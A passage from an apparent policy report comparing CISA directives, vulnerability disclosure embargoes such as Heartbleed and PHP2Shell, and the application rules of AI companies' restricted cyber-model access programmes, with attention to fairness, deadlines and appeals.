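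CISA could reply that a leftover directive hardly matters to an agency that has already complied, while a fixed expiry date might release agencies that have not. For example, a 2016 directive on network equipment gave agencies 45 days to comply, but they finished about two years late. If it had lapsed after 45 days, the slowest agencies would have been released from work they still needed to do. A short term that CISA could renew would have avoided this problem. With six-month terms, someone would have had to reconsider the SolarWinds directive about ten times.

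An open-ended restriction does much more harm when it cuts off a defender's access to an AI model, so a fixed end date matters more in that case.

### How CISA prepares its standing directives

CISA moved the work of most of those emergency directives into a standing one, where it should have more time to consult. GAO's *Information Technology* (2020) examined how well that consultation worked, reviewing five of the eight binding operational directives that had been issued since 2015 and a random sample of 12 agencies. The audit excluded emergency directives, of which there had been only one by November 2019, so it is at best indirect evidence about how CISA behaves in an emergency.

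CISA's draft procedure called for early discussions with NIST and others. But NIST officials told GAO that DHS often contacted them only one to two weeks before issuing a directive, and then did not always use their technical comments. CISA officials admitted that they had coordinated case by case, and explained that some directives had to go out quickly because the risk was high. One example was the 2016 directive on network equipment, which responded to a specific hacking threat.

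That explanation is reasonable for the network equipment but not for every directive. In October 2017 DHS ordered agencies to improve the security of their email and websites, with deadlines of 90 days, 120 days and a year. Those deadlines were long enough that a few more weeks of consultation would have delayed the work only slightly. Officials at the General Services Administration, which arranges many of the government's technology contracts, told GAO that nobody had consulted them about vendors before this directive. DHS later had to grant a temporary exception to agencies that relied on their email vendors to switch off an old form of encryption and could not do it themselves. Earlier consultation might well have caught the problem.

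A May 2015 directive gave agencies 30 days to fix critical vulnerabilities that DHS found by scanning their internet-facing systems. According to the audit, over four years agencies fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 within that time, or roughly 69 per cent.

| Year from May 21 | Fixed within 30 days | Median time to fix | Average time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 58% | 16 days | 53 days |
| 2016–17 | 87% | 6 days | 18 days |
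| 2017–18 | 85% | 6 days | 13 days |
| 2018–19 | 61% | 11 days | 34 days |

DHS officials blamed the poor final year on a 35-day partial government shutdown, when many of the people who fix vulnerabilities were not at work. The earlier improvement suggests that a clear deadline and regular scans help. But the figures begin with the directive, so they can't show how much of the improvement it caused.

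These are also the audit's most reliable results, because DHS could check them with its own scans. It did so for two of the five directives and relied on agencies' own reports for the other three, including the one on Kaspersky. DHS also fell behind on the assessments it was required to make of the government's most important systems, completing 61 of 142 in fiscal 2018 and 73 of 142 the next year.

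GAO made four recommendations and has since closed all of them as implemented. In March 2020, five weeks after the audit came out, DHS finalized a procedure for when to involve NIST, OMB and others. In April 2021, CISA added a method for choosing which agency reports to verify. The other two recommendations concerned the assessments of important systems, and DHS responded with new performance measures, simpler assessments and more staff. In explaining why it closed the recommendation on consultation, GAO describes the new procedure but not how early DHS has consulted NIST since. The closure is therefore good evidence that DHS changed its rules, but weaker evidence that it changed what it does in practice.

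### Deadlines decided in advance

Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA issued on June 10, 2026, settles in advance how quickly agencies must fix each kind of flaw. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the deadline depends on four questions:

- Can the public reach the affected system, for example over the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
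- Does a successful attack give partial or total control of the system?

Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days* lists the resulting deadlines as three days, two weeks, two months or the next scheduled system upgrade. CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every vulnerability in the CVE register. Each agency only has to work out whether its system is exposed, so it can find its deadline almost immediately, without holding a meeting or asking for permission.

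CISA consulted agencies and gave them time to prepare before the directive's deadlines took effect. According to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*, Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said the directive used years of feedback from agencies and others. Agencies had 60 days to update their procedures and 180 to start meeting the deadlines. CISA found that 1 per cent of vulnerabilities would need a fix within three days, while more than 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade. Paubox traces these figures to one large agency, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. If they are roughly typical, the directive spares agencies much hurried work on flaws that attackers will probably never use.

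Accounts conflict on which flaws the three-day rule covers. Butera said that it applies to flaws with three or more of the four attributes. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), says that it applies to flaws with all four, and that agencies must then also check whether an attacker has already got in.

The difference matters for flaws that CISA has not yet listed, such as those in OpenEMR during the first three weeks of attacks. If the rule requires all four attributes, an agency running OpenEMR on the open internet would not have faced the three-day deadline during those weeks, but on Butera's account it might have. Wiley Rein also points out that the guidance does not cover flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them or that have no patch. CISA will still need emergency directives for those, as it did for SolarWinds.

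The new deadlines become compulsory only on December 7, 2026, so no compliance record exists yet. Wiley Rein called them "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Butera thought agencies could meet the three-day deadline and said this was why CISA had not chosen 24 hours. GAO's old figures partly support the sceptics. Even in the two best years, the median critical flaw took six days to fix, so at least half would have missed a three-day deadline. Agencies have since lost staff and money, but they can now put off most other patching, and many have had practice with short deadlines such as the one in February.

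When compliance figures appear, they may show more overdue flaws simply because CISA can see more systems. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) notes that many agencies had blocked the addresses from which CISA scans their systems, and that CISA has ordered them to lift the blocks immediately. Under the earlier directive on KEV-listed flaws, agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

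### How far the precedent applies to access decisions

CISA's directives show that an authority can give reasons, notify those affected and consider milder measures while acting within hours. But CISA has an easier task than a company that controls a restricted model. It tells agencies of its own government to protect their systems. An agency may resent the work, but it has no business to lose, and it shares CISA's interest in keeping attackers out. CISA also gives the same instruction to every agency that uses the affected product. It doesn't have to decide which agencies deserve help or whether one is an impostor, so it has little opportunity to favour anyone.

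Of CISA's directives, the disconnection orders most resemble suspending an account. CISA acted on incomplete evidence, preserved records, narrowed its first order within days, and in the Ivanti case published the conditions for reconnecting at the outset. A company could do all of this when it suspects that an intruder controls a customer's account. It should also provide a prompt hearing and an end date, which the statute lacks, because a suspended customer has interests at stake and may be innocent. The vendors in these cases were in a similar position, and the statute gave them the least protection.

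The precedent is much weaker for deciding which applicants to admit. A company could adapt the four questions in BOD 26-04 to decide whether the hospital maintainer needs an answer within a day or can wait for the two-week check. But these questions measure how much the hospitals need help, not whether the applicant maintains their software. An impostor who claimed to maintain the most exposed hospital program would therefore get the fastest answer.

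## How do disclosure embargoes decide who is told early?

Long before anyone restricted an AI model, software maintainers were deciding whom to tell early about security flaws. A disclosure embargo gives a few organisations time to prepare before a flaw is published, while everyone else learns of it at the same time as attackers.

An embargo starts with a private report. The maintainer confirms the flaw, begins a fix, and decides who else needs to know, mostly organisations that must act before users can be safe. PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites, relies on many such organisations. Barnes (2026) explains in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that the PHP project publishes source code, but people install packages that Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat or others build from it.

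The recipients test the fix, prepare their own versions, and wait for an agreed hour when everyone publishes. The group also needs a rule for a leak or an attack before then. When the PHP team announced its release of October 21, 2026, it reserved the right to publish earlier if details of the flaws became public or evidence of active exploitation appeared, according to Redmond (2026), in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*. The announcement didn't define such evidence, and within hours people were arguing about it.

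### Three sets of written rules

Makers of Linux distributions, which are operating systems built around the Linux kernel, share unpublished flaws on a private mailing list called linux-distros. Openwall, the security project that runs it, allows at most 14 days of secrecy. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes 45 days after it receives a report, whether or not a patch exists. For most of its history, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. The table uses CERT/CC's long-standing policy and the rules that Project Zero adopted in 2021.

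| | linux-distros | CERT/CC | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns early | Member distributions | Vendors, and trusted parties who can help or are at risk | The vendor |
| Usual limit | 14 days from the first message to the list | 45 days from the report | 90 days from the report; technical details follow 30 days after a timely patch |
| Extension | None | Possible in unusual cases, such as a flaw in a technical standard | 14 days if the patch is nearly ready |
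| Earlier publication | When the details become public | Possible if attackers are using the flaw | After 7 days if attackers are using the flaw |

The linux-distros limit is the strictest. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* states a preference for embargoes under seven days and allows a few hours in extreme cases. Openwall (2012) allowed up to 19 days for flaws reported on a Thursday or Friday, so that publication could move to a Monday or Tuesday, but Openwall has since returned to the flat limit.

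These limits can't be compared directly because they start at different times. According to a 2023 proposal for the Linux kernel's documentation, archived on Patchew, the kernel's own security team counts from the day a fix exists, while linux-distros counts from the first message to the list. Openwall therefore tells people who find a kernel flaw to contact the kernel team first and wait for the fix before writing to the list. The flaw may have been kept secret long before the distributors' 14 days begin.

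According to a 2017 post on the oss-sec mailing list, an applicant for membership needs an actively maintained distribution with users outside its own organisation, and a public record, at least a year long, of fixing security flaws within ten days of publication. If a distributor takes months to issue a fix, hearing about the flaw two weeks early does little for it or its users. Each applicant must post its request publicly in a separate thread, so outsiders can check the evidence and compare cases (Openwall, 2017).

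These criteria exclude some people who have done nothing wrong. A new distribution can't show a year of fixes, and a clinic with a slow supplier gets no early protection, even if it didn't choose that supplier. CERT/CC can accommodate such cases more easily because it can give early notice to critical infrastructure sites it believes are at risk. But it also decides partly by whom it already trusts, which is harder for a refused party to dispute than a missed ten-day deadline.

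Project Zero leaves the choice of further recipients to the vendor. Since July 2025 it has also tried announcing, about a week after a report, which product has a flaw and when its deadline falls, without technical details, so that outsiders can prepare to install a fix. But a hint may be enough for a capable AI model to find the flaw. Chainguard, a company that sells secured software packages, heard on October 16, 2026 that something was coming in PHP. According to its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, the company found the flaw that night using its own tools and an AI model it had simply asked to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP.

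A public fix can be an even better hint to attackers about a vulnerability. A discussion on the oss-sec mailing list concerned Linux kernel fixes that developers had already published without drawing attention to the security problem. Postponing the distributors' updates would leave most Linux users exposed to any attacker who read the developers' public messages. Few people had the skill to use those messages when the discussion began, but AI models can now do much of the work.

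### Who was left out of Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that encrypts much of the web's traffic. It let attackers read passwords and secret keys from a server's memory. Ben Grubb reconstructed who knew about it, and when, in an April 2014 timeline for the *Sydney Morning Herald*. Neel Mehta, a Google engineer, had found the flaw by March 21. Google started patching its own servers, then told the OpenSSL team on April 1. Cloudflare and Akamai, which deliver web pages for many large sites, also patched before the public knew.

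OpenSSL planned to publish on April 9. Then Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found the same flaw independently, and on April 7 its report reached OpenSSL through the Finnish authorities. OpenSSL published that day, reasoning that two discoveries so close together made further secrecy dangerous. A few distributors had received a warning without details only hours before, while Yahoo, Twitter and Amazon's cloud business had received no warning at all.

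Google therefore had about 17 days to protect itself, and most of the world had none. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) found no evidence of attacks before the flaw became public, but it recorded the first attempts within a day afterward. Somebody used the flaw that week to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers from the Canada Revenue Agency. Being left out did harm mainly because the attacks began so soon after the public announcement.

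The same researchers emailed the operators of some servers that were still vulnerable weeks later. These operators were nearly 50 per cent more likely to patch than those the researchers had not yet contacted. An organiser who can't safely tell small operators early can still write to them directly on the day of publication, when there is no secret to keep.

In September 2014, OpenSSL published a policy on who would get early notice of serious flaws. It would give makers of general-purpose operating systems a few days' notice through the linux-distros list, because most sites get OpenSSL from them. The policy ruled out selling early notice and told recipients not to advertise that their customers had been safe before everyone else. OpenSSL kept the group small because every extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

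The risk of a leak can grow quickly with the number of recipients. If each of *n* recipients leaks independently with probability *q*, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at 1 per cent, that chance is about 10 per cent for ten recipients and about 63 per cent for a hundred. Nobody knows the value of *q*, and it surely differs between recipients. But to keep the overall risk the same, each member of a group of a hundred must be about a tenth as likely to leak as each member of a group of ten.

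### Seven months of Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in processor design that let a program read data it should not have been able to access. They were especially serious in cloud computing, where strangers' programs share a machine. Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws on June 1, 2017. The companies aimed to publish on January 9, 2018, far beyond Project Zero's usual 90 days, because the fixes required changes to processors' internal code and to every major operating system. Public changes to Linux set off speculation and press reports, and the companies published on January 3, 216 days after Project Zero told them.

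Amazon, Google and Microsoft spent months preparing their clouds. DigitalOcean, a smaller competitor, complained that Intel's embargo had limited its ability to understand the problem. After publication, several small providers set up a shared chat channel and worked out what to do. The developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, heard about the problem in late December, but the developers of OpenBSD, a similar system, heard only when everyone else did. OpenBSD's founder, Theo de Raadt, called this "selective disclosure".

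Intel also did not tell the US government early. It told members of Congress that it had not informed US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, because it had seen no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaws. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in January 2018 that Intel had meanwhile told some customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. Several American lawmakers worried that China's government could have learned of the flaws through these companies.

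The defence was that early recipients had to help build or test the fixes. That explains why Microsoft had to know, since Windows needed changing. It is a less convincing reason for excluding DigitalOcean, which had to do the same work on its servers as Amazon. The large clouds gained months of protection and a commercial advantage over a rival that could do nothing about it. Telling every small provider in June would have been reckless, but a second group could have joined in December, once most of the fixes existed.

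Some fixes were still unreliable after seven months of preparation. On January 22, Intel told customers to stop installing its new processor code because some computers were restarting unexpectedly. Secrecy gives a group time to prepare, but it also excludes people who might have noticed such problems.

### PHP2Shell

The PHP embargo of 2026 arose from a flaw that PHP's developers had suspected for two years. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer fixing a problem found by an outside audit in 2024 noticed that PHP might corrupt its own memory when it ran out of space. Nobody could demonstrate an attack. The security team had to choose by consensus among several fixes, each with drawbacks, and work stalled and restarted for months because members feared choosing wrongly. The foundation, which pays many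 of PHP's developers, called this a structural failure, and the team has begun to move towards majority decisions.

Restricted AI models then exposed the danger. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme gives open-source projects access to cyber models that are not on general sale, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026). The security firm Calif began examining PHP under the programme on July 30, and twelve days later it reported a way to take over a server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security firm Wiz sent further ways to attack it on August 24. The final release fixed two related flaws, together known as PHP2Shell.

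The group then grew in stages. The PHP team brought in distributors and web firewall makers such as Cloudflare, which could block attacks on sites that were slow to patch. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts that the team did not know how to reach. By the end, close to 100 vendors were taking part, according to Nils Adermann, a foundation board member. Chainguard received the full details on October 17, more than nine weeks after Calif's report and four days before the release.

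A large host was thus more likely than a small one to hear early, partly because it had contacts who could introduce it. Building a list this way is understandable in an emergency, but it is unfair to a small company that hosts clinics' websites and knows nobody at OpenAI. OpenEMR, the health-record program in the earlier example, is written in PHP.

### How the secret came out

Somebody tried to use the flaw on October 17. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's security team, which later found the attempt in the records of one of its decoy servers. The attacker had used an anonymising service, and Amazon could not tell how they had learned of the flaw. Someone in the group may have leaked it, or the attacker may have found it unaided, much as Chainguard had the night before with only a hint.

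The public leak came at about 15:00 UTC on October 20, when the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that one forum user admitted breaking the embargo and said they had not known about any restrictions. Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake and deleted it, but copies spread and sped up other people's work on exploits, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. The PHP team brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on October 21, but could not publish at once because distributors were still packaging the fix.

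Chainguard did not wait and released fixed versions of PHP to the public at 07:41 UTC on October 21. Lorenc gave three reasons: Chainguard had found and exploited the flaw with little effort, much about it was already public, and other companies in the group had confirmed that attackers were using it. Adermann replied that the group had seen people probing and trying to exploit the flaw, but no confirmed success. They also disagree on whether Chainguard warned anyone. Lorenc says he told the group immediately, but Adermann says nobody contacted the PHP team.

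Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, sides with the PHP team. He argues that if probing were enough to end an embargo, no embargo could last, because somebody is always probing. The foundation complained mainly that attackers could study Chainguard's fix for more than six hours while everyone else was still waiting for theirs. Six hours is long enough for today's AI models to turn some fixes into exploits.

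Amazon's records give Lorenc some support, because they show several apparently separate attackers trying exploits between 02:00 and 08:00 UTC that morning, though Amazon could not say whether any would have worked on a real system. The leak was his better argument, since the PHP team had named publicity as a reason to release early. But the team had reserved that decision for itself and knew which distributors were not ready, and Chainguard could have asked the team. In its favour, Chainguard acted openly, explained itself within a day, and gave the fix to people who were not its customers. This is roughly what Gross recommends for officials who break a rule in an emergency, and part of the group refused to excuse Chainguard.

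Neither side had a written definition of "active exploitation", and the emergency was a bad time to agree on one. A group could settle beforehand whether failed attempts count, and name two or three people who can be woken at night to decide.

### The attacks that followed

Hundreds of websites went offline on October 21 while their owners waited for the fix or installed it. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that limited access. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the release.

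Most of this activity seems to have failed. By October 26, researchers at the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity confirmed 35 successful break-ins, but only on decoys he had deliberately made easy to attack. Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell but withdrew the claim two days later.

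On October 25, the security firm Dream found signs of a Chinese campaign, apparently aided by AI, that had taken full control of 25 servers by combining PHP2Shell with another flaw. Some of the servers belonged to an organisation linked to the US government. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) instead gives the count as 24 firewalls.

In December, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of known victims doesn't show whether it had. One explanation for the low number is that the attack must hit the same part of a server's memory twice, which is easy on a quiet test machine and hard on a busy website. But the firm Trail of Bits says it has an unpublished exploit that works on ordinary servers under load. Rapid patching may also have prevented attacks that nobody can count.

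The embargo helped people on old software least. Greig cites a scan that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates. The PHP team helped others adapt the fix for some of these versions. Even so, researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

The fix was also incomplete. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that the project patched seven more critical flaws in November, one of which it had missed in October. Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the foundation, had warned that the same mistake could occur in many places in PHP's code, and that missing one would mean another release.

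### How long should a secret last?

Economists have studied disclosure embargoes mainly as a way to get vendors to patch sooner. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu model a public body, such as CERT/CC, that chooses how long to keep a flaw secret, and a vendor that then chooses when to release a patch. Working faster costs the vendor more, and it bears only part of its users' losses, so it tends to patch later than would be best for everyone. A deadline makes delay more expensive for the vendor, and the public body can usually do some good by setting one shorter than the vendor would like.

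In a simplified version with invented numbers, preparing a patch in *t* days costs the vendor 900/*t*, and users lose 1 per day while the flaw is secret, because an attacker might find it. The total cost, 900/*t* + *t*, is lowest at 30 days, when it is 60. If the vendor bears only a quarter of users' losses, it minimises 900/*t* + *t*/4 instead and takes 60 days, which raises the total cost to 75.

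Now the public body promises to publish on day 30. If users would lose 4 per day after publication without a patch, the vendor finds it worthwhile to finish by day 30, and the total falls to 60. But if they would lose only 2 per day, the vendor feels less pressure and takes about 42 days. Users then go 12 days after publication without a patch, and the total is about 76, slightly worse than with no deadline. A deadline works only if the vendor fears missing it and is able to meet it. The PHP team's trouble before August was partly a shortage of people who understood the code, which a deadline would not have fixed.

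Evidence suggests that publication prompts vendors to patch. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Telang and Yubao Yang, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a vulnerability database. It found that, at any given moment, a vendor that had not yet patched was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. The data are from the early 2000s, before most vendors had permanent security teams.

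Project Zero's more recent figures also fit the theory. Vendors fixed 93 per cent of the 376 flaws the team reported under its 90-day deadline from 2019 to 2021. The average time to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. The team deals mostly with large companies that expect its reports, so a small maintainer would probably take longer.

AI should shorten the best embargo, because it makes a second discovery more likely while the flaw is secret. In the example, if the daily loss during secrecy rises from 1 to 4, the ideal time for a patch falls from 30 days to 15. Older estimates of rediscovery were modest. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris (2017) studied more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and estimated that different people found 15 to 20 per cent of them at least twice within a year. In the PHP case, two teams reported the same root cause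 on the same day, and a third company, Chainguard, found it in one night. One case can't establish a new rate, and Chainguard knew where to look, but planning for ten weeks without a second discovery now seems optimistic.

In *Market for Software Vulnerabilities? Think Again* (2005), Karthik Kannan and Telang use a model to compare a public body that warns everyone with a company that sells early warnings to subscribers. The company has a reason to let information leak, because attacks on non-subscribers make a subscription more valuable. Unless something prevents such leaks, the market almost always does worse than the public body. This result supports OpenSSL's refusal to sell early notice, and it gives AI companies a reason to be wary of reserving their best defensive tools for their largest customers.

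There is little good data on how long embargoes last or how often they leak, though the embargoes in the famous cases all ended sooner than planned. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could not find the date of the first private report for any of the flaws they studied. In 2017 Openwall made one member responsible for publishing average embargo lengths for linux-distros, after finding that such tasks had been what a post on the oss-sec mailing list called "everyone's and no one's responsibility".

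| Flaw | From private report to publication | Days ahead of plan | What forced the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | 6 days | 2 | A second discovery |
| Meltdown and Spectre | 216 days | 6 | Press reports and speculation |
| PHP2Shell | 71 days | 1 | A leak |

These cases are famous partly because something went wrong, so they provide little evidence about the many embargoes that end without incident on the agreed day. They do suggest that organisers should have something ready to publish before the planned date.

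### Reviewers who see the evidence first

An organisation can also show a discovery to independent experts before it tells most of the people affected. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results about lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The results included a new attack that would itself need a quantum computer. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* the same month, so its members had presumably seen the work in advance. They concluded that the attack did not break the US encryption standards, expected it to improve, and advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards.

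PHP's users had nothing comparable on October 20, only rumours and a deleted video, and some switched off their websites. A short statement from outside experts, ready on the day of the leak, might have helped them judge the danger. The cryptographers had an easier job, since nobody could use the attack that week. A review of PHP2Shell would also have let more people know the secret. A company that picks its own reviewers can pick friendly ones. Publishing who appointed the reviewers, how long they had and what they could see would let outsiders judge how independent the review was.

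### What AI access programmes can borrow

The linux-distros criteria would suit the hospital maintainer well. An AI company could check within an hour or two whether a project has users outside its own organisation and how quickly it has fixed past flaws. This evidence is public and hard for an impostor to fake, though the company would still have to confirm that the applicant speaks for the project. Publishing each application, as linux-distros does, would be riskier because a list of hospital projects that want help finding flaws would interest attackers. The company might publish its criteria and totals but keep the names private.

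An end date is harder to apply to restricted AI models. When an embargo ends, everyone learns of the flaw and most people can install a fix the same day, so the unfairness to those left out ends after six days or seven months. On linux-distros, whoever reported the flaw must disclose it publicly as soon as the embargo ends, according to a 2022 post on the oss-sec mailing list. A company may never release a restricted AI model, and if it does, attackers get the model at the same time as everyone else, with no patch to install against it. The company can still promise each refused applicant a date when someone will review the case again.

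If an embargoed flaw leaks, publishing the fix to everyone helps defenders catch up with attackers. But opening a model to everyone after an intruder takes over one partner's account would make things worse. The company should instead close the account and warn the people whose flaws the intruder may have seen. The release of an open-weight model with similar abilities is a closer parallel to a leaked flaw. After such a release, refusing the hospital maintainer mostly keeps a defender from using what attackers already have, so the company could commit in advance to reconsidering its refusals within a few days.

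## How is early access to cyber-capable AI decided now?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each limit their strongest cyber models to defenders they have approved, and each has its own rules for approving them. Since June 2026, the US government has also taken part in some of these decisions, under a framework it has not published.

### Project Glasswing

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of releasing it generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, because scanning large programs with the model can be expensive.

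About eight weeks later, on June 2, Anthropic added around 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. It chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Choosing by the number of people at risk makes sense when places are scarce, but it favours big projects. OpenEMR, with more than 200 million patients, might well have qualified, but a record system with three million probably would not have, however badly its hospitals needed help. The announcement gave no way to contest being left out.

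The first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by the time of the expansion. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, so eight weeks was a large part of the head start that hospitals and water companies could have had. However, Anthropic spent much of that time consulting.

### Applying to Anthropic

Anthropic has since moved from picking partners to taking applications. Its help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, describes three tiers of access, all of which include Mythos 5.2, the company's newest restricted model. Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether vulnerabilities are real. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Individuals can apply only for Defense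 Access.

The hospital maintainer would need a paid account, a government photo ID and a description of the work, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. That is much faster than the two-week check in the earlier examples, but it may establish less, because a passport shows who the applicant is but not whether they maintain the hospital program. Anthropic relies partly on later monitoring to make up for this, and members normally have to let it retain their data.

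Red Team applicants have to prove more. A testing firm can, for example, point to a recent CVE credit or full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. A smaller firm without such proof can show a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The OpenEMR attacker that called itself an "authorised lab" would have had trouble meeting these requirements.

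Anthropic aims to complete reviews for Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand currently makes them slower. It sets no target for Specialized Access, where it reviews every organisation together with the US government. An applicant who qualifies for a lower tier gets that tier while the rest of the review continues. This is a good way to reduce the harm from waiting, because the applicant can start defensive work before Anthropic decides about the riskier tools.

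Anthropic lengthened its target for deciding on applications from two business days in July to seven by early October. Neither figure measures how long applicants waited.

Anthropic promises to email a decision or a request for more information, but it doesn't promise to explain a refusal. In October, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed general grounds on which it might refuse an organisation, including the risk that somebody could force the organisation to hand over its access and the risk of misuse if its customers are mainly military, intelligence or police bodies. As with Kaspersky, an applicant can fail on such grounds without having done anything wrong. But Kaspersky received answers to its arguments, while a refused applicant may not learn which ground applied.

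A refused applicant can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, but Anthropic publishes no way to appeal to a different reviewer. By contrast, in an approval email from September, Anthropic (2026) gave the customer a form for contesting individual requests that its safeguards had wrongly blocked.

Anthropic may "review, narrow, or withdraw program access at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It does not promise a warning, an explanation or a hearing afterwards. Former Glasswing members moved into the Specialized tier without needing new approval for current models. This avoided interrupting their work, but a similar organisation applying today has to pass an in-depth review.

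### Applying to OpenAI

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added more levels in the spring, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the present two tiers. Daybreak Blue makes some general models less likely to refuse defensive work. Daybreak Red gives approved organisations access to specialised cyber models. Red customers need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, and Johnson reports that only a limited number of them could use it at first.

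An individual maintainer could apply only for Blue, and would need to be an adult with a paid plan, a verified identity and a physical security key. Blue includes none of the specialised cyber models and leaves the ordinary safeguards on OpenAI's strongest general model in place. OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It doesn't explain how it measures that ability, and a small project could find it hard to demonstrate.

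OpenAI publishes no target time for a decision. Infrastructure operators, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can also ask for subsidised use, but OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns them not to count on eligibility, a model or any particular timeline.

Individuals who are refused access learn little about why. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, support staff cannot override a decision or give details of the checks behind it, and applicants can try again only if the verification process offers another attempt. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a support employee told a security researcher that the process allowed no retries or appeals. The researcher had passed the identity check but still could not get access, although a colleague on the same team had been approved and Anthropic had given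 the researcher access immediately.

Another applicant, in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, could not even submit a new passport, because an automatic check earlier in the process now rejected the account. Support would not share the criteria for that check. People whose applications go smoothly seldom post about it, so these complaints don't show how often such problems occur. They do show that withholding reasons can leave applicants unable to tell whether OpenAI has refused them or its software has failed.

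OpenAI gives better explanations when it withdraws access for a simple reason. An individual who removes the required security key or leaves an eligible plan receives a notice naming the problem, but fixing the problem doesn't restore access automatically. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user describes losing access in July because their plan had lapsed, buying an eligible one, and getting stuck in verification.

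OpenAI also withdrew access from some Blue users after finding a technical fault in its verification. It apologised and invited them to reapply, without guaranteeing that they would regain access. It may have had good reason to repeat the checks, but unless it suspected misuse, it could have let these users keep their access for a few days while it did so.

Businesses accept stricter terms. Under its contract for the programme, OpenAI can suspend or end a customer's access at its sole discretion, without a refund. If someone uses the customer's credentials in breach of the terms and this harms a third party, the customer must cover OpenAI's resulting liabilities, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. This gives customers a strong reason to protect their accounts, but a small hospital supplier might not survive one large claim.

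One recent dispute shows that notice can help even without a formal appeal. OpenAI told Blue members that it would soon use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even where they had chosen not to share it. Members objected publicly. According to Johnson, a safety lead at the company then clarified that members could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data to prevent abuse.

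### Applying to Google

Google publishes much less. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that it would limit its Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber model to governments and trusted partners, meaning organisations chosen for early access. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that the company had given no selection criteria.

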